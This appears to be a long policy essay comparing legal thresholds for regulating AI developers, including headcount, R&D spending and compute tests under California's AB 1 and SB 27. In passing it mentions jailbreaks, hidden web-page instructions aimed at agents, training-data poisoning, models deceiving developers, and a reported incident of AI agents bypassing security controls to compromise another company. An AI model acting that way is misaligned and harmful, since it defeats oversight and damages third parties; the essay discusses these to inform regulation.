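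Outside evaluators found a more modest effect on the pace of progress. METR studied Anthropic from August to October 2026 and estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. According to a summary by Globaia, METR would not be surprised if the true factor was 1.3 or 3, and it attributes roughly 80% of the speed-up to AI, mostly through help to human researchers. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR's evaluators had found most informative. Progress can also increase less than staff output does, because researchers still have to wait for chips to run their experiments.

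Even the cautious figures matter for a legal threshold. If AI lets each employee do *m* times as much work, a company with *E* employees can do what once took

E × m

people. If *m* is 2, a company just below the EU's limit of 250 employees can do the work of about 500. If *m* is 4, as Anthropic's researchers estimated, it can do the work of about 1,000. Anthropic also writes that companies with 100 employees can increasingly match the output of companies with 1,000, which would make *m* equal to 10. Anthropic sells the tools in question and has an interest in high estimates, but a legislature that chose a headcount threshold in 2024 would already have reason to revise it.

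It would be hard to know how far to lower the threshold, because AI won't necessarily make companies smaller, at least at first. Chan and colleagues point out that people may become more valuable as long as some essential step, such as choosing a research direction, still depends on them. One developer might cut its staff while another hires more people to direct AI agents, and the two could be equally capable.

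Cutting researchers can create risk, because fewer people are left to review what the AI does and to make important decisions. If a law applied only above a certain headcount, a developer that cut staff could fall outside it just as human oversight weakened. Chan and colleagues recommend that companies track the number of researchers on each team, such as pretraining or safety. A regulator could ask developers already covered by a compute test to share these figures confidentially, and look more closely at any developer whose safety staff was shrinking as its use of AI grew.

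### Which duties should depend on headcount?

Headcount is a good basis for relief from paperwork, such as shorter forms, longer deadlines and free advice, so the EU's use of it in the AI Act is sensible. AI may gradually weaken this case too, since a model that can write software can also draft technical documentation. But someone at the company still has to check the draft and take responsibility for it, and a ten-person firm has few people who can do that.

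Headcount also suits many workplace rules because it measures how many people the rules protect. If an employer uses AI to monitor or rate its staff, a larger workforce exposes more people to the AI's mistakes. US federal law on job discrimination applies to employers with at least 15 employees, and an EU directive requires companies with at least 50 workers to set up internal channels for reporting wrongdoing. An anonymous channel would be little use in a laboratory of six people, because everyone could guess who had written the report.

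Hiring is different, because it affects applicants as well as employees. A popular company with 30 employees might use AI to reject thousands of applicants a year. The number of applicants would be a better criterion for deciding which companies should have to explain those decisions or check them for discrimination.

For catastrophic risk, headcount should not decide whether a developer has to assess its models, protect them against theft or report dangerous incidents. A laboratory of 200 people could reasonably get a simpler form for its safety assessment, but it should have to look for the same dangers as a company with 20,000 employees, because the harm a stolen model could cause does not depend on how many people built it.

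## Is spending on AI research and development a better test?

A laboratory can spend billions of dollars on AI before it has customers and without hiring many people, so tests based on revenue or headcount may not cover it, but a test based on its research and development (R&D) budget would. Ball and Ramakrishnan argued for such a test in July 2025, and on 7 December 2026 California legislators introduced two bills that use an R&D spending test.

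### The $1 billion trigger

Ball and Ramakrishnan offer sample wording for a statute that would apply to anyone who spent more than $1 billion on certain AI research in the previous calendar year, or who plans to spend that much in the current one. It would count any activity meant to develop or train advanced AI models on large and varied data, if the stated or foreseeable aim is a model that can handle many kinds of intellectual task and reason at least about as well as a typical person.

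A bank that spends $2 billion a year on fraud-detection software would fall outside this definition because the software does only one job. The laboratory with no revenue would come under the law as soon as it adopted a budget above $1 billion. If a start-up raised $3 billion and spent $150 million a month from January 2027, a rule based only on the previous calendar year's spending would not apply until January 2028, after the start-up had spent $1.8 billion. The sample wording includes planned spending, so it would apply from January 2027, although the regulator would need some way to learn about the plan.

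The $1 billion figure is only an illustration. A legislature could choose another amount, count only spending on compute, or apply the law to companies that meet a threshold for either compute spending or total R&D spending. Compute spending is easier to check, because cloud companies send bills for it. But total R&D spending also includes the salaries of the people who find better training methods, and those methods are a large part of what makes a developer important. When they wrote, Ball and Ramakrishnan thought five to ten American companies were building frontier systems.

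### Risks that belong to the company

Their main argument is that some of the worst risks don't come from any single model. Suppose a developer discovers a much better training method and guards it badly. A foreign government could steal the method and use it to train a powerful model. A rule about how developers handle their models would not require the developer to protect the method. It also would not require the developer to properly check new employees, one of whom might sabotage its safety systems, or stop its managers from quietly abolishing the committee meant to prevent such failures.

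Models can also be more dangerous in combination than separately. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a developer whose strongest model can carry out long tasks by itself but lacks secret information about biological weapons. The developer also has a much weaker model that contains such information. Testing each model separately might reveal no serious danger, but someone with access to both could combine them. Internal use raises a similar problem. If a developer uses a model to trade on financial markets, the risk depends partly on the developer's trading strategy, staff and other software.

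A 2026 incident fits this argument. According to the lawyer Goli Mahdavi in Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026), hundreds of AI agents coordinated, got around security controls and compromised the systems of another company, Hugging Face. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has sued OpenAI, alleging that it did not adequately secure and monitor its models during testing (White, *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills*). If the allegation is right, the fault lay in how OpenAI tested its models, and a duty that began at release would have come too late.

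These examples are good reasons to give a developer duties that cover its whole organisation. They are weaker reasons to use spending as the trigger, because a law could instead apply to any company that has trained one very large model and regulate everything the company does. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept this and call such a law a sensible intermediate step. Their argument for a spending trigger depends more on how well it would keep working as AI changes.

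### A trigger that survives new methods

AI developers change their methods every few months, while the list of companies that can afford to compete at the frontier changes more slowly. Ball and Ramakrishnan therefore expect legislators would have to revise a spending threshold much less often than a compute threshold. Most legislators are not AI experts, so they would also find it easier to follow changes in company budgets than changes in training methods.

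Their best example is OpenAI's o1-mini, a small reasoning model that did better than many frontier models at coding and mathematics. It almost certainly took less than 10^26 operations to train, so California's SB 1047 would not have covered it. A law based on spending would have applied to OpenAI because of its budget, without requiring any measurement of o1-mini.

A spending trigger also doesn't discourage developers from testing their models for dangerous abilities, because whether the law applies depends on their R&D budget and not on what the tests find. If a law applied only to developers whose models had shown dangerous abilities, a developer could avoid it by not looking for them. That would be especially harmful now, because the public learns much of what it knows about these dangers from developers' own tests.

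### Why banks are a better comparison than drugs

US law regulates medicines mainly product by product. A drug takes years to develop, the process changes little from year to year, and a pill that has left the factory rarely becomes more dangerous because of what the manufacturer does later. A safe financial product, by contrast, can become risky overnight because of a failure inside the bank, so US law imposes many financial rules on the institution, often according to its size.

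Ball and Ramakrishnan think AI developers are more like banks. A model that was safe at release can become unsafe when users discover a jailbreak, a way to make it ignore its restrictions. An attacker can also hide instructions on a web page that an AI agent will read, or plant material in the training data that makes the model misbehave later. Keeping a widely used system safe takes constant work, which a single approval before release can't replace.

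The comparison works best for developers that run their models on their own servers, where they can watch for attacks and correct faults. When a developer publishes a model's parameters, anyone can copy and alter the model, and the developer can't recall it. Continuously supervising the company would then do little about existing copies, so the decision to publish matters much more than anything the company does afterwards.

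### No need to define a "new model"

Laws that require a report for each new model have to define what counts as new. This is hard because developers fine-tune existing models, combine them and add software around them. A broad definition would require a report after every small adjustment, while a narrow one would leave out adjustments that greatly increase a model's abilities.

Under the company-based approach, a developer would instead report at regular intervals on any important new abilities or dangerous tendencies in the models it trains, stores or offers. Between these reports, it would also disclose major decisions, such as using a new form of training likely to make its systems much more capable. These duties would apply whether the developer called the result a new model or an update. The approach would also suit a rule on model specifications, which describe how a model should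 behave. The developer could write one specification for all its models or several for different models, as long as every public model had an up-to-date one.

Someone would still have to decide which decisions are "major" and which gains are substantial, but a mistake would affect only the timing of a report. In a law with a model-based trigger, a mistake about what counts as one model could determine whether the developer has any duties.

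### Could companies split themselves up?

A developer might evade the threshold by dividing its research among several legal entities that each spend less than $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan answer that courts and regulators already treat related companies as one for some purposes in banking, bankruptcy and labour law. They add that so few companies are near the frontier that a developer would attract attention if it suddenly became four companies with budgets of $900 million each.

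This is a convincing answer for companies with a common owner, but it doesn't help when a developer pays an independent firm to do part of the research. It also assumes that the developer is already well known. A laboratory with several subsidiaries and no products would be much less conspicuous than OpenAI.

### What about dangerous developers behind the frontier?

The second objection is more serious. If many companies can build models that help people make biological weapons, a law that covers only the biggest spenders will miss most of them. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that the biggest spenders would still need their own rules, because their models would be the first to show new dangers, such as skilfully deceiving their developers during training. They are right, but this only shows that their proposal would be necessary in that case. They don't claim that it would be enough, and admit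 that they lack "any very good answer" for the remaining risks.

They mention a second law that could cover firms behind the frontier that work on a particular danger. This would work only while there were few such firms, and they doubt that would last. They also mention strict limits on owning and using powerful models, which might reduce the risk but would threaten personal liberty and might fail without international cooperation. They are most confident about large investments in protecting critical infrastructure, probably with the help of frontier models.

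A fixed spending threshold also has some of the weakness of a compute threshold, since the cost of reaching a given ability falls. Let *g* be the yearly gain in training efficiency and *p* the yearly growth in the number of operations a dollar buys. An ability that costs $1 billion today would cost

$1 billion / (g × p)

a year from now. If a dollar buys twice as many operations every 2.1 years, as Heim and Koessler reported, *p* is about 1.39. With the slower efficiency estimate described earlier, a halving of the required compute every 8.4 months, *g* is about 2.7 and the cost falls to around $270 million. With Epoch AI's central estimate of a tenfold gain, it falls to $72 million.

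The real decline would probably be slower, because researchers' salaries don't fall with the price of computing. Even so, a company that copied last year's best model might spend far less than the $1 billion threshold. The threshold is therefore a good way to find the companies likely to discover new dangers first, but it is poorly suited to stopping others from reproducing dangers that are already known.

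### AB 1 replaces revenue with spending

Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's AB 1, the ASSURE Act, would strengthen SB 53. Washenko (2026) reports in *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies* that the bill would extend the state's rules to more companies. One reason is that it would lower the compute threshold. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *RTFB* that the new threshold would be 10^25 operations, which is a tenth of the current one and the same as the EU's.

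The bill also changes the test for the upper tier. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026), her official page on the bill, describes large frontier developers as those that spend more than $100 million a year on frontier AI R&D, whereas SB 53 uses revenue. Let *C* be the operations used to train a developer's largest model and *S* its yearly spending on frontier R&D. The developer would be

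- a frontier developer if *C* > 10^25;
- a large frontier developer if *C* > 10^25 and *S* > $100 million.

The laboratory with no revenue could therefore enter the upper tier. If it paid 200 employees an average of $300,000 a year and spent $50 million a year on computing, it would spend $110 million a year on R&D. This assumes that all 200 work on frontier research and that AB 1 counts their pay, as the second California bill does. The FRONTIER Act's July text also counted spending, but it required revenue as well, which kept such a laboratory out of the higher tiers.

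Being in the upper tier would matter more than it does now. Bauer-Kahan's proposal would place state-assigned evaluators inside large frontier developers. A developer would have to assess whether a frontier model posed a catastrophic risk before releasing it or using it internally. It would also have to report critical incidents within 24 hours, or within one hour if lives were in imminent danger. The state's Office of Emergency Services could issue emergency orders, including orders to suspend a model's training or use, according to Newsweek.

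Bauer-Kahan justifies reserving the strongest requirements for large developers by saying that they have the resources to meet them. Spending on AI R&D is reasonable evidence that a developer has those resources. If evaluators and assessments cost a developer $5 million a year, they would add less than 5% to an R&D budget above $100 million, whether the money came from customers or investors. A test based on frontier R&D spending would also exclude irrelevant sales, so an oil company's oil revenue would no longer put it in the upper tier.

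However, a spending test could discourage safety work. If the law counts money spent on securing and evaluating models, a developer with a $98 million budget would enter the upper tier by adding a $3 million security programme. Excluding safety work would avoid this, but it would give companies a reason to describe ordinary research as safety research.

### SB 27 limits research itself

Senator Josh Becker's SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, has a higher spending threshold and much more demanding rules. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing SB 27*, examine it for the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress. They report that it would apply to a "very large frontier developer", which must meet two conditions:

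- it spent more than $1 billion on frontier AI R&D over the last 12 months, counting compute and staff pay;
- it has trained at least one model with more than 10^25 FLOP.

The start-up that spends $150 million a month from January 2027 would pass $1 billion in July. Ball and Ramakrishnan's wording, which counts planned spending, would cover it six months earlier, and a rule based on the previous calendar year would cover it six months later.

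From April 2027, the bill would cap the share of its compute that such a developer may devote to frontier R&D, including training, experiments and AI agents that do research. After last changing a frontier model, the developer would also have to wait a set period before using that model internally to automate frontier research. During the wait, it could still train and test the model, sell access to it and use it for safety and security. The bill does not yet specify the percentage or the length of the wait.

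A cap on the share of compute would be hardest on a developer without customers. If the cap were 50%, a company that already uses half its chips to answer customers' questions would not have to change anything, while a laboratory that only does research would have to move half its chips to safety work, rent them out or leave them idle. A lack of revenue lightens a laboratory's duties under SB 53 but could make them heavier under SB 27.

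The table applies the tests to four invented developers.

| Developer | SB 53 | AB 1 | SB 27 | Ball and Ramakrishnan's wording |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No revenue; spends $300 million a year; largest model 5 × 10^25 | Not covered | Upper tier | Not covered | Not covered |
| Conglomerate with $20 billion in revenue; spends $80 million a year; largest model 1.2 × 10^26 | Upper tier | Lower tier | Not covered | Not covered |
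| AI company with $2 billion in revenue; spends $4 billion a year, mostly on its largest models; largest model 5 × 10^26 | Upper tier | Upper tier | Covered | Covered |
| Spends $2 billion a year, all on general-purpose models below 10^25 | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Covered |

### Moving the work to smaller models

The last developer in the table illustrates a criticism that Lifland and colleagues make of SB 27. Only R&D spending on models above 10^25 FLOP counts towards the $1 billion. A company could spend $3 billion a year, $900 million of it on models above that threshold and $2.1 billion on smaller ones, and avoid the cap. Lifland and colleagues fear that companies could arrange this at little cost.

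The 10^25 threshold also weakens the restrictions on companies that SB 27 does cover. While a developer waits out the required period for a large new model, it could use a new model below the threshold for research. Lifland and colleagues think training methods are probably improving so fast that such a model can already outperform the older, larger models that the developer could still use during a wait of several months.

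The efficiency estimates described earlier support this only in part. For a new model trained with just under 10^25 operations to match an older one trained with 10^26, training must become about ten times as efficient. That takes about a year at Epoch AI's central estimate and just under seven months at MIRI's much faster rate. If the required wait were two or three months, the new model would probably still be behind, unless its developer narrowed the gap through distillation or methods improved faster than either estimate. If the wait were nine months or more, the loophole could be serious.

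Lifland and colleagues recommend removing or revising the exemption for models below 10^25. For the spending test, legislators could still require that a company has trained one model above the threshold, and then count all its spending on general-purpose AI research. The company in the example would then have $3 billion of relevant spending instead of $900 million. The hybrid that Ball and Ramakrishnan describe works in much the same way.

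### Moving the work to other companies

Lifland and colleagues also worry about outsourcing. A start-up that is not a very large frontier developer could use such a developer's newest model for AI research without waiting, and the start-up's work would not count towards the developer's cap. If the start-up then sold its discoveries to the developer, the developer would benefit from research it was not allowed to do itself.

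The definition of spending might make this easier. SB 27 counts compute and staff pay, and a fee to an outside laboratory is not clearly either one. The FRONTIER Act's July text would count the fee, because it includes all amounts that a company pays or incurs to develop AI. But even a broad definition would not bring the start-up's own computing under the developer's cap. To do that, the law would have to count research done on a developer's behalf or limit what customers may do with a new model.

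Nobody has yet had a reason to try this, so its scale is hard to predict. Frontier developers treat their training methods as valuable secrets and would hesitate to share them with a contractor. But a start-up founded by former employees might need little instruction.

These criticisms come from supporters of the bill. Lifland and colleagues want AI development to slow down and have advised one of SB 27's co-sponsors, the Secure AI Project. They think the bill could gain the world as much as a year, though they call that figure quite optimistic. They therefore look for ways the law might be too weak, and give less attention to companies it might burden needlessly. They also point out that independent checks of developers' compute reports would not begin until October 2028, 18 months after the cap.

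### Other ways to combine spending with a second test

A Michigan bill, HB 4668, has no compute threshold and covers any entity that spent at least $100 million in the past year and at least $5 million on a single model, according to Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow*. The second condition excludes a company that trains 100 small models for $1 million each.

A proposed California ballot measure, the *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, contains a scale test that requires a company to meet any two of four financial measures. A laboratory with no revenue would meet the test if it had raised $2 billion and spent $600 million a year on AI research. It could not avoid the test by delaying its first sale, as it can under SB 53. But a company that has raised a lot of money usually also has a high valuation, so a well-funded start-up that does little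 frontier research could meet the test on those two measures alone.

| Instrument | Spending test | What else the test requires |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ball and Ramakrishnan's wording | More than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research, last calendar year or planned for this one | Nothing |
| Michigan HB 4668 | At least $100 million in the past year | At least $5 million on one model |
| FRONTIER Act, July text, large developers | At least $1 billion on AI development over 36 months | A model above 10^26 operations and revenue above $50 million |
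| AB 1, large developers | More than $100 million a year on frontier AI R&D | A model above 10^25 operations |
| SB 27 | More than $1 billion in 12 months on R&D for models above 10^25 FLOP | At least one such model |
| California ballot proposal, scale test | More than $500 million a year on AI R&D | One of: valuation above $10 billion, with AI a substantial part of the business; more than $1 billion raised for AI; more than $500 million in yearly AI revenue |

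A compute condition makes a spending test more precise. Without one, officials have to decide whether a project aims at a model that reasons about as well as a person, and a company could dispute that for years. A compute threshold gives officials a number to start from, but it also excludes any company that does its best work with small models, which is the problem Ball and Ramakrishnan wanted to avoid. The test could instead require either a large model or a very large budget. That would cover more companies by mistake, though few would meet a budget threshold of $1 billion.

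### Reactions to the California bills

Bonta, Encode AI and the Secure AI Project sponsor both bills. Becker argued that competition between developers is "eclipsing safety checks", according to White. At the same press conference, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, said that companies neglect basic safety practices because none is willing to fall behind. In Newsweek, Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project said that full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, might begin in 2027. In these statements, Becker, Adler and Woodside don't explain why the sponsors chose spending over revenue, but the choice suits their concern because, if the danger comes from the research itself, research spending is a more direct indicator of it than sales are.

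The clearest objection from industry is to compute thresholds. In October 2026 the venture capitalist David Sacks criticised a draft federal bill, which he attributed to Anthropic, for treating models above 10^25 FLOP as frontier models. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports his warning that the bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". AB 1 has the same compute threshold, and by the projection given earlier a run of that size may now cost only about $4 million. His objection therefore has some force against AB 1's lower tier, but much less against the upper tier or SB 27, because a start-up with a $4 million model would be far below either spending threshold.

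Some employees of the companies concerned welcomed the bills, though not on their companies' behalf. Mowshowitz reports that Jason Wolfe of OpenAI supports both and that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind hopes Google will too. Another commentator, posting as Roon, liked AB 1 but doubted that a cap on the share of compute was a good measure.

Mowshowitz also expects opponents to accuse the bills of protecting the leading laboratories from competition. He replies that the meaningful restrictions apply only to those laboratories, so OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would be at a disadvantage. His reply is persuasive for SB 27, because a rival that spends $900 million a year could do as much research as it liked while the leaders had to hold back.

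## Which organisations would each test catch?

Real organisations rarely publish all the numbers that a test needs. The comparison below applies six tests to five real organisations and two invented ones:

- the EU test: a training run above 10^25 FLOP;
- the California test, from SB 53's upper tier: a run above 10^26 and yearly revenue above $500 million;
- the AB 1 test: a run above 10^25 and more than $100 million a year in research spending;
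- the SB 27 test: a run above 10^25 and more than $1 billion a year in research spending;
- the cluster test: control of a computing cluster rated at 10^20 FLOP/s or more, about 100,000 H100s;
- the headcount test: at least 250 employees.

### What the organisations have published

Alphabet, Google's parent, had revenue of $127.58 billion from July to September 2026, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). At that rate it takes in $500 million about every nine hours. According to its annual report for 2024, it had about 183,000 staff and spent $49 billion on research and development, including work unrelated to AI. Google keeps its training compute secret, but Transformer's article grouped Gemini 1.0 with GPT-4 and Llama 3.1, which took roughly 2 × 10^25 and 4 × 10^25 operations. Google had therefore probably passed 10^25 by the end of 2023.

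Anthropic had to disclose its finances before it offered shares to the public in November 2026. Its revenue for the first nine months of that year was $33.24 billion (Milwaukee Sun, *Anthropic prices IPO at USD 83 per share*). The California test uses revenue from the previous calendar year, but the result is the same. Anthropic's revenue was $1.16 billion in the first half of 2025 (Franzen, 2026, *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT*) and another $1.38 billion in the third quarter (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). It had 5,300 employees at the end of September 2026 (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*).

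Most of Anthropic's $8.9 billion computing bill for the first half of 2026, or more than $4.4 billion, went to research and development, according to Downing (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. At that pace, Anthropic spends $100 million on R&D computing in about four days and $1 billion in about six weeks, excluding staff pay.

Anthropic doesn't publish its training compute either, but it could easily use more than 10^26 operations to train a model. Clark estimated in 2024 that a run of that size would cost $104 million, which is just over 1% of the half-year's computing bill. The data centre Amazon runs for Anthropic in Indiana has about 700,000 H100-equivalents and could complete the run in about four days at 40% of its rated speed.

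Fortune (2025) reported that Safe Superintelligence, Ilya Sutskever's laboratory, had no revenue in February 2025. It had raised $1 billion in 2024 and then another $2 billion without a product, according to The Decoder. A newsletter post, *The $30 Billion Bet*, estimates its staff at roughly 50. In July 2026 the company made a deal with Nvidia that will increase its computing power by an "order of magnitude", according to SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia’s Vera Rubin platform* (2026).

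Safe Superintelligence is probably still a rich laboratory with little revenue. It is private, so outsiders can't confirm that it has sold nothing since February 2025. But it has about 50 people and no known product, and it would have needed more than $500 million in revenue in a year to exceed the California test's threshold.

DeepSeek has not published its revenue, research budget or total stock of chips. Its technical report on V3, from December 2024, credits about 200 people and describes training on 2,048 Nvidia H800s, a version of the H100 made for the Chinese market. That run took 3.3 × 10^24 operations by the formula given earlier. V3 is now two years old, and a successor with twice the active parameters and twice the training data would take four times as many operations, or 1.3 × 10^25.

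CoreWeave's March 2025 prospectus reports revenue of $1.9 billion for 2024, 881 employees at the end of that year and more than 250,000 graphics processors in 32 data centres. The company was growing fast, so its current figures are probably higher.

The hypothetical start-up has 40 employees, $5 million in yearly revenue and a research budget of $8 million. It fine-tunes Llama 3.1 405B on 10 billion tokens, which takes 2.4 × 10^22 operations, or less than three days on 256 rented H100s. At Clark's price of $2 per chip-hour, the run costs about $34,000.

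The bank, also invented, has $50 billion in revenue and 80,000 employees, and spends $2 billion a year on software that detects fraud and assesses loan applications. It owns 2,000 H100s and has never trained a model with more than 10^22 operations.

| Organisation | Revenue | Staff | Research spending | Largest known training run | Computing power |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Google (Alphabet) | $127.6 billion, July to September 2026 | 183,000, end of 2024 | $49 billion on all research, 2024 | Above 10^25 by 2023 (estimate); later runs unpublished | About a quarter of the world's AI computing power, end of 2025 (estimate) |
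| Anthropic | $33.2 billion, January to September 2026 | 5,300, September 2026 | More than $4.4 billion on computing alone, January to June 2026 | Unpublished; almost certainly above 10^26 | Owns little; uses a site with about 700,000 H100-equivalents (estimate) |
| Safe Superintelligence | None in February 2025; later unpublished | About 50 (estimate, undated) | Unpublished | Unknown | Unknown; about tenfold growth expected from July 2026 deal |
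| DeepSeek | Unpublished | About 200 credited, December 2024 | Unpublished | 3.3 × 10^24, December 2024 (calculated); later runs may be larger | 2,048 H800s used for V3; total unknown |
| CoreWeave | $1.9 billion, 2024 | 881, end of 2024 | None known on frontier models | None known | More than 250,000 graphics processors, end of 2024 |
| Start-up (invented) | $5 million a year | 40 | $8 million a year | 2.4 × 10^22 | Owns none |
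| Bank (invented) | $50 billion a year | 80,000 | $2 billion a year on AI software | 10^22 | 2,000 H100s |

### The results

| Organisation | EU: 10^25 | California: 10^26 and $500 million revenue | AB 1: 10^25 and $100 million research | SB 27: 10^25 and $1 billion research | Cluster: 10^20 FLOP/s | 250 employees |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Google | Yes | Almost certainly | Yes | Yes | Almost certainly | Yes |
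| Anthropic | Yes | Almost certainly | Yes | Yes | Only if renting counts | Yes |
| Safe Superintelligence | Unknown | No | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | No (estimate) |
| DeepSeek | Not for V3 | Not for V3 | Not for V3 | Not for V3 | Unknown | Not in 2024 |
| CoreWeave | No | No | No | No | If all its sites count together | Yes |
| Start-up | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| Bank | No | No | No | No | No | Yes |

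The AB 1 and SB 27 columns simplify the bills. SB 27, for instance, counts only research spending on models above 10^25 FLOP, and no developer publishes how much of its research spending goes to those models. Anthropic would fall below $1 billion only if less than about a quarter of its research computing in the first half of 2026 went to such models and it spent nothing on them in the rest of the year.

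### The laboratory without revenue

Safe Superintelligence falls outside the California test because its revenue is too low, however large its models are. The AB 1 test would catch it if it has trained a model with more than 10^25 operations and spends more than $100 million a year.

It could easily do both. If its 50 employees cost $1 million each, it could spend another $50 million on computing before reaching $100 million. That would rent about 2,850 H100s for a year at $2 an hour each. At 40% of their rated speed, those chips would complete 3.6 × 10^25 operations, more than three times the threshold. A company with $3 billion to spend is unlikely to have used less than this for long, so if it has trained a large model, the AB 1 test very probably covers it.

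A regulator concerned with catastrophe would consider the California result an error. The company's stated aim is to build AI that is smarter than humans, and investors have funded the attempt. At most, the company would fall in SB 53's lower tier, where a laboratory that releases no models never has to publish a transparency report.

A competition authority would see no error, because a company without customers can't overcharge anyone or shut out rivals. The authority might take an interest if a larger company tried to buy the laboratory.

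Complying with a safety framework could take up a much larger share of the laboratory's staff than of its money. The laboratory has raised about $60 million per employee, so a framework that cost $2 million would use less than 0.1% of its funds. But if the framework needed two people full-time, it would take up 4% of the staff. A legislator worried about compliance costs could therefore reasonably offer the company shorter forms or official advice, but would have little reason to exempt it.

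Anthropic was once closer to this position. In 2023, the year it first put Claude on sale, it spent $433 million on computing and infrastructure, according to Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (Epoch AI). If even a quarter of that went to research, Anthropic's research spending was already above $100 million. A spending test can therefore cover a future market leader while its business is still small.

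### The difference between $100 million and $1 billion

Google and Anthropic pass both spending thresholds by wide margins, so the choice of threshold hardly matters for them. Google's spending would fall below $1 billion only if frontier AI made up less than about 2% of Alphabet's 2024 research budget. Among these organisations, the choice matters most for Safe Superintelligence.

If the laboratory spends $300 million a year, the AB 1 test covers it and the SB 27 test does not. If it spends $50 million on pay, it would need to spend about $950 million on computing to reach the $1 billion threshold, enough to rent about 54,000 H100s all year. Spending at that rate would use up $3 billion in three years. The laboratory has probably been below the threshold for most of its existence, but the Nvidia deal could change that. If it used to spend $100 million a year on computing, buying ten times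 as much at the same price would bring its computing bill to $1 billion.

Whether the SB 27 test is wrong to leave out a company that only does research depends on what the law requires. SB 27 is meant to slow research that might get out of human control, and a regulator with that aim would want to include such a company. But the bill's cap on research computing would be especially severe for a company without customers. AB 1 mostly requires assessments and outside scrutiny, which makes its lower threshold easier to defend.

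### DeepSeek is below every training threshold

All four tests that include training compute miss V3, because its training compute is below both California's threshold of 10^26 and the EU's lower threshold of 10^25. Replacing revenue with research spending doesn't change the result, since V3 would still fail the compute condition.

A threshold of 3 × 10^24 operations would cover DeepSeek's V3. Clark's 2024 figures imply that a training run of that size cost about $3 million, and if prices have fallen as projected earlier, it now costs little more than $1 million. Many start-ups and some universities could afford that. A legislator concerned about compliance costs would therefore consider it worse to lower the threshold than to miss DeepSeek.

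A regulator concerned with catastrophe would probably want the rules to cover DeepSeek, because the company published V3's parameters and anyone could copy the model or remove its safeguards. The EU could still designate such a model individually. A competition authority might be glad that the rules didn't cover DeepSeek, since a cheap rival limits what the leading developers can charge.

A spending test without a compute condition might catch DeepSeek, but based on the known numbers, its spending would be almost exactly AB 1's figure. If its 200 people cost $300,000 each and it rented 2,048 chips all year at $2 an hour, it would spend $96 million. Chinese salaries may be lower, and DeepSeek may have many more chips. With the same staff costs and chip prices, it would need about 54,000 chips to reach $1 billion.

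### Renters and owners

The cluster test can give opposite results for Anthropic and CoreWeave, depending on how the law defines control. Anthropic rents nearly everything. In the first half of 2026 it spent $482 million on property and equipment, but had signed about $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started (Global Data Center Hub, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*). Even if it had spent the whole $482 million on chips, at an assumed $30,000 each, it would have bought only about 16,000.

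Under a test based on ownership, Amazon would therefore have the duties for the Indiana site, and Anthropic would have none. Anthropic also rents Nvidia chips that SpaceX owns. It now plans to lease data centres for its sole use, while partners secure the buildings and power and manage the sites (Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). A law that counted long leases as control could require the owner to report the cluster and Anthropic to assess its models.

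Whether CoreWeave exceeds the threshold depends on what counts as one cluster. Its 250,000 processors would together exceed it if they averaged at least 40% of an H100's speed. Spread evenly over 32 sites, they would come to fewer than 8,000 per site, less than a tenth of the threshold. But the sites surely differ in size, and the company has expanded since then, so one site might exceed the threshold by itself.

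For a regulator concerned with catastrophe, covering CoreWeave is a mistake only if the law gives the company a developer's duties. A competition authority might also want to know about large clusters, since developers that can't find another supplier may have to accept poor terms. CoreWeave has $1.9 billion in revenue, so compliance costs are a weak objection to giving it reporting duties.

### Headcount picks out the wrong companies

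The headcount test covers CoreWeave and the bank, neither of which trains frontier models. It misses Safe Superintelligence and, going by the 2024 headcount figure, DeepSeek. A regulator concerned with catastrophe would consider all four results errors.

The DeepSeek result is also less certain than it looks. DeepSeek grew out of High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund, and the EU's definition counts the staff of any company that controls a firm. If High-Flyer controls DeepSeek, the combined staff could exceed 250. DeepSeek may also have hired many people since V3.

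The test works better for compliance costs. It shows that the 40-person start-up needs relief and the 80,000-person bank doesn't. It is much less useful for market power. Anthropic earned about $6 million per employee in nine months, so its staff numbers are a poor guide to its size in the market.

### The start-up and the bank

None of the six tests covers the start-up, because it used only about 1/1,600 of the compute Meta used to train the original Llama model. If a law added Meta's compute to the start-up's, the total would be 3.8 × 10^25 operations, and the EU test would cover the start-up even though it spent only $34,000. Anyone concerned with compliance costs would consider that an error.

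Most adaptations are harmless, but someone could spend the same $34,000 on removing a model's safeguards, which might worry a regulator concerned with catastrophe. If thousands of companies can do this, supervising each of them is impractical, and the regulator would likely achieve more by imposing duties on the original developer before it publishes the model's parameters.

Only the headcount test would catch the bank. Its $2 billion of AI spending is above both research thresholds, but the compute condition excludes the bank because it has no model above 10^25 operations. Leaving it out is correct for a regulator concerned with catastrophe or with a developer's market power. A consumer-protection agency would need a rule about loan decisions instead of a lower threshold.

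### Google and Anthropic get almost the same results

The tests hardly distinguish between Google and Anthropic, even though Alphabet's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was 7.5 times Anthropic's. Treating them alike is reasonable in a law on catastrophic risk, because both companies build frontier models and can afford to comply with strict duties. The tests would be a poor basis for a law on market power, because they ignore most of the difference in the companies' size.

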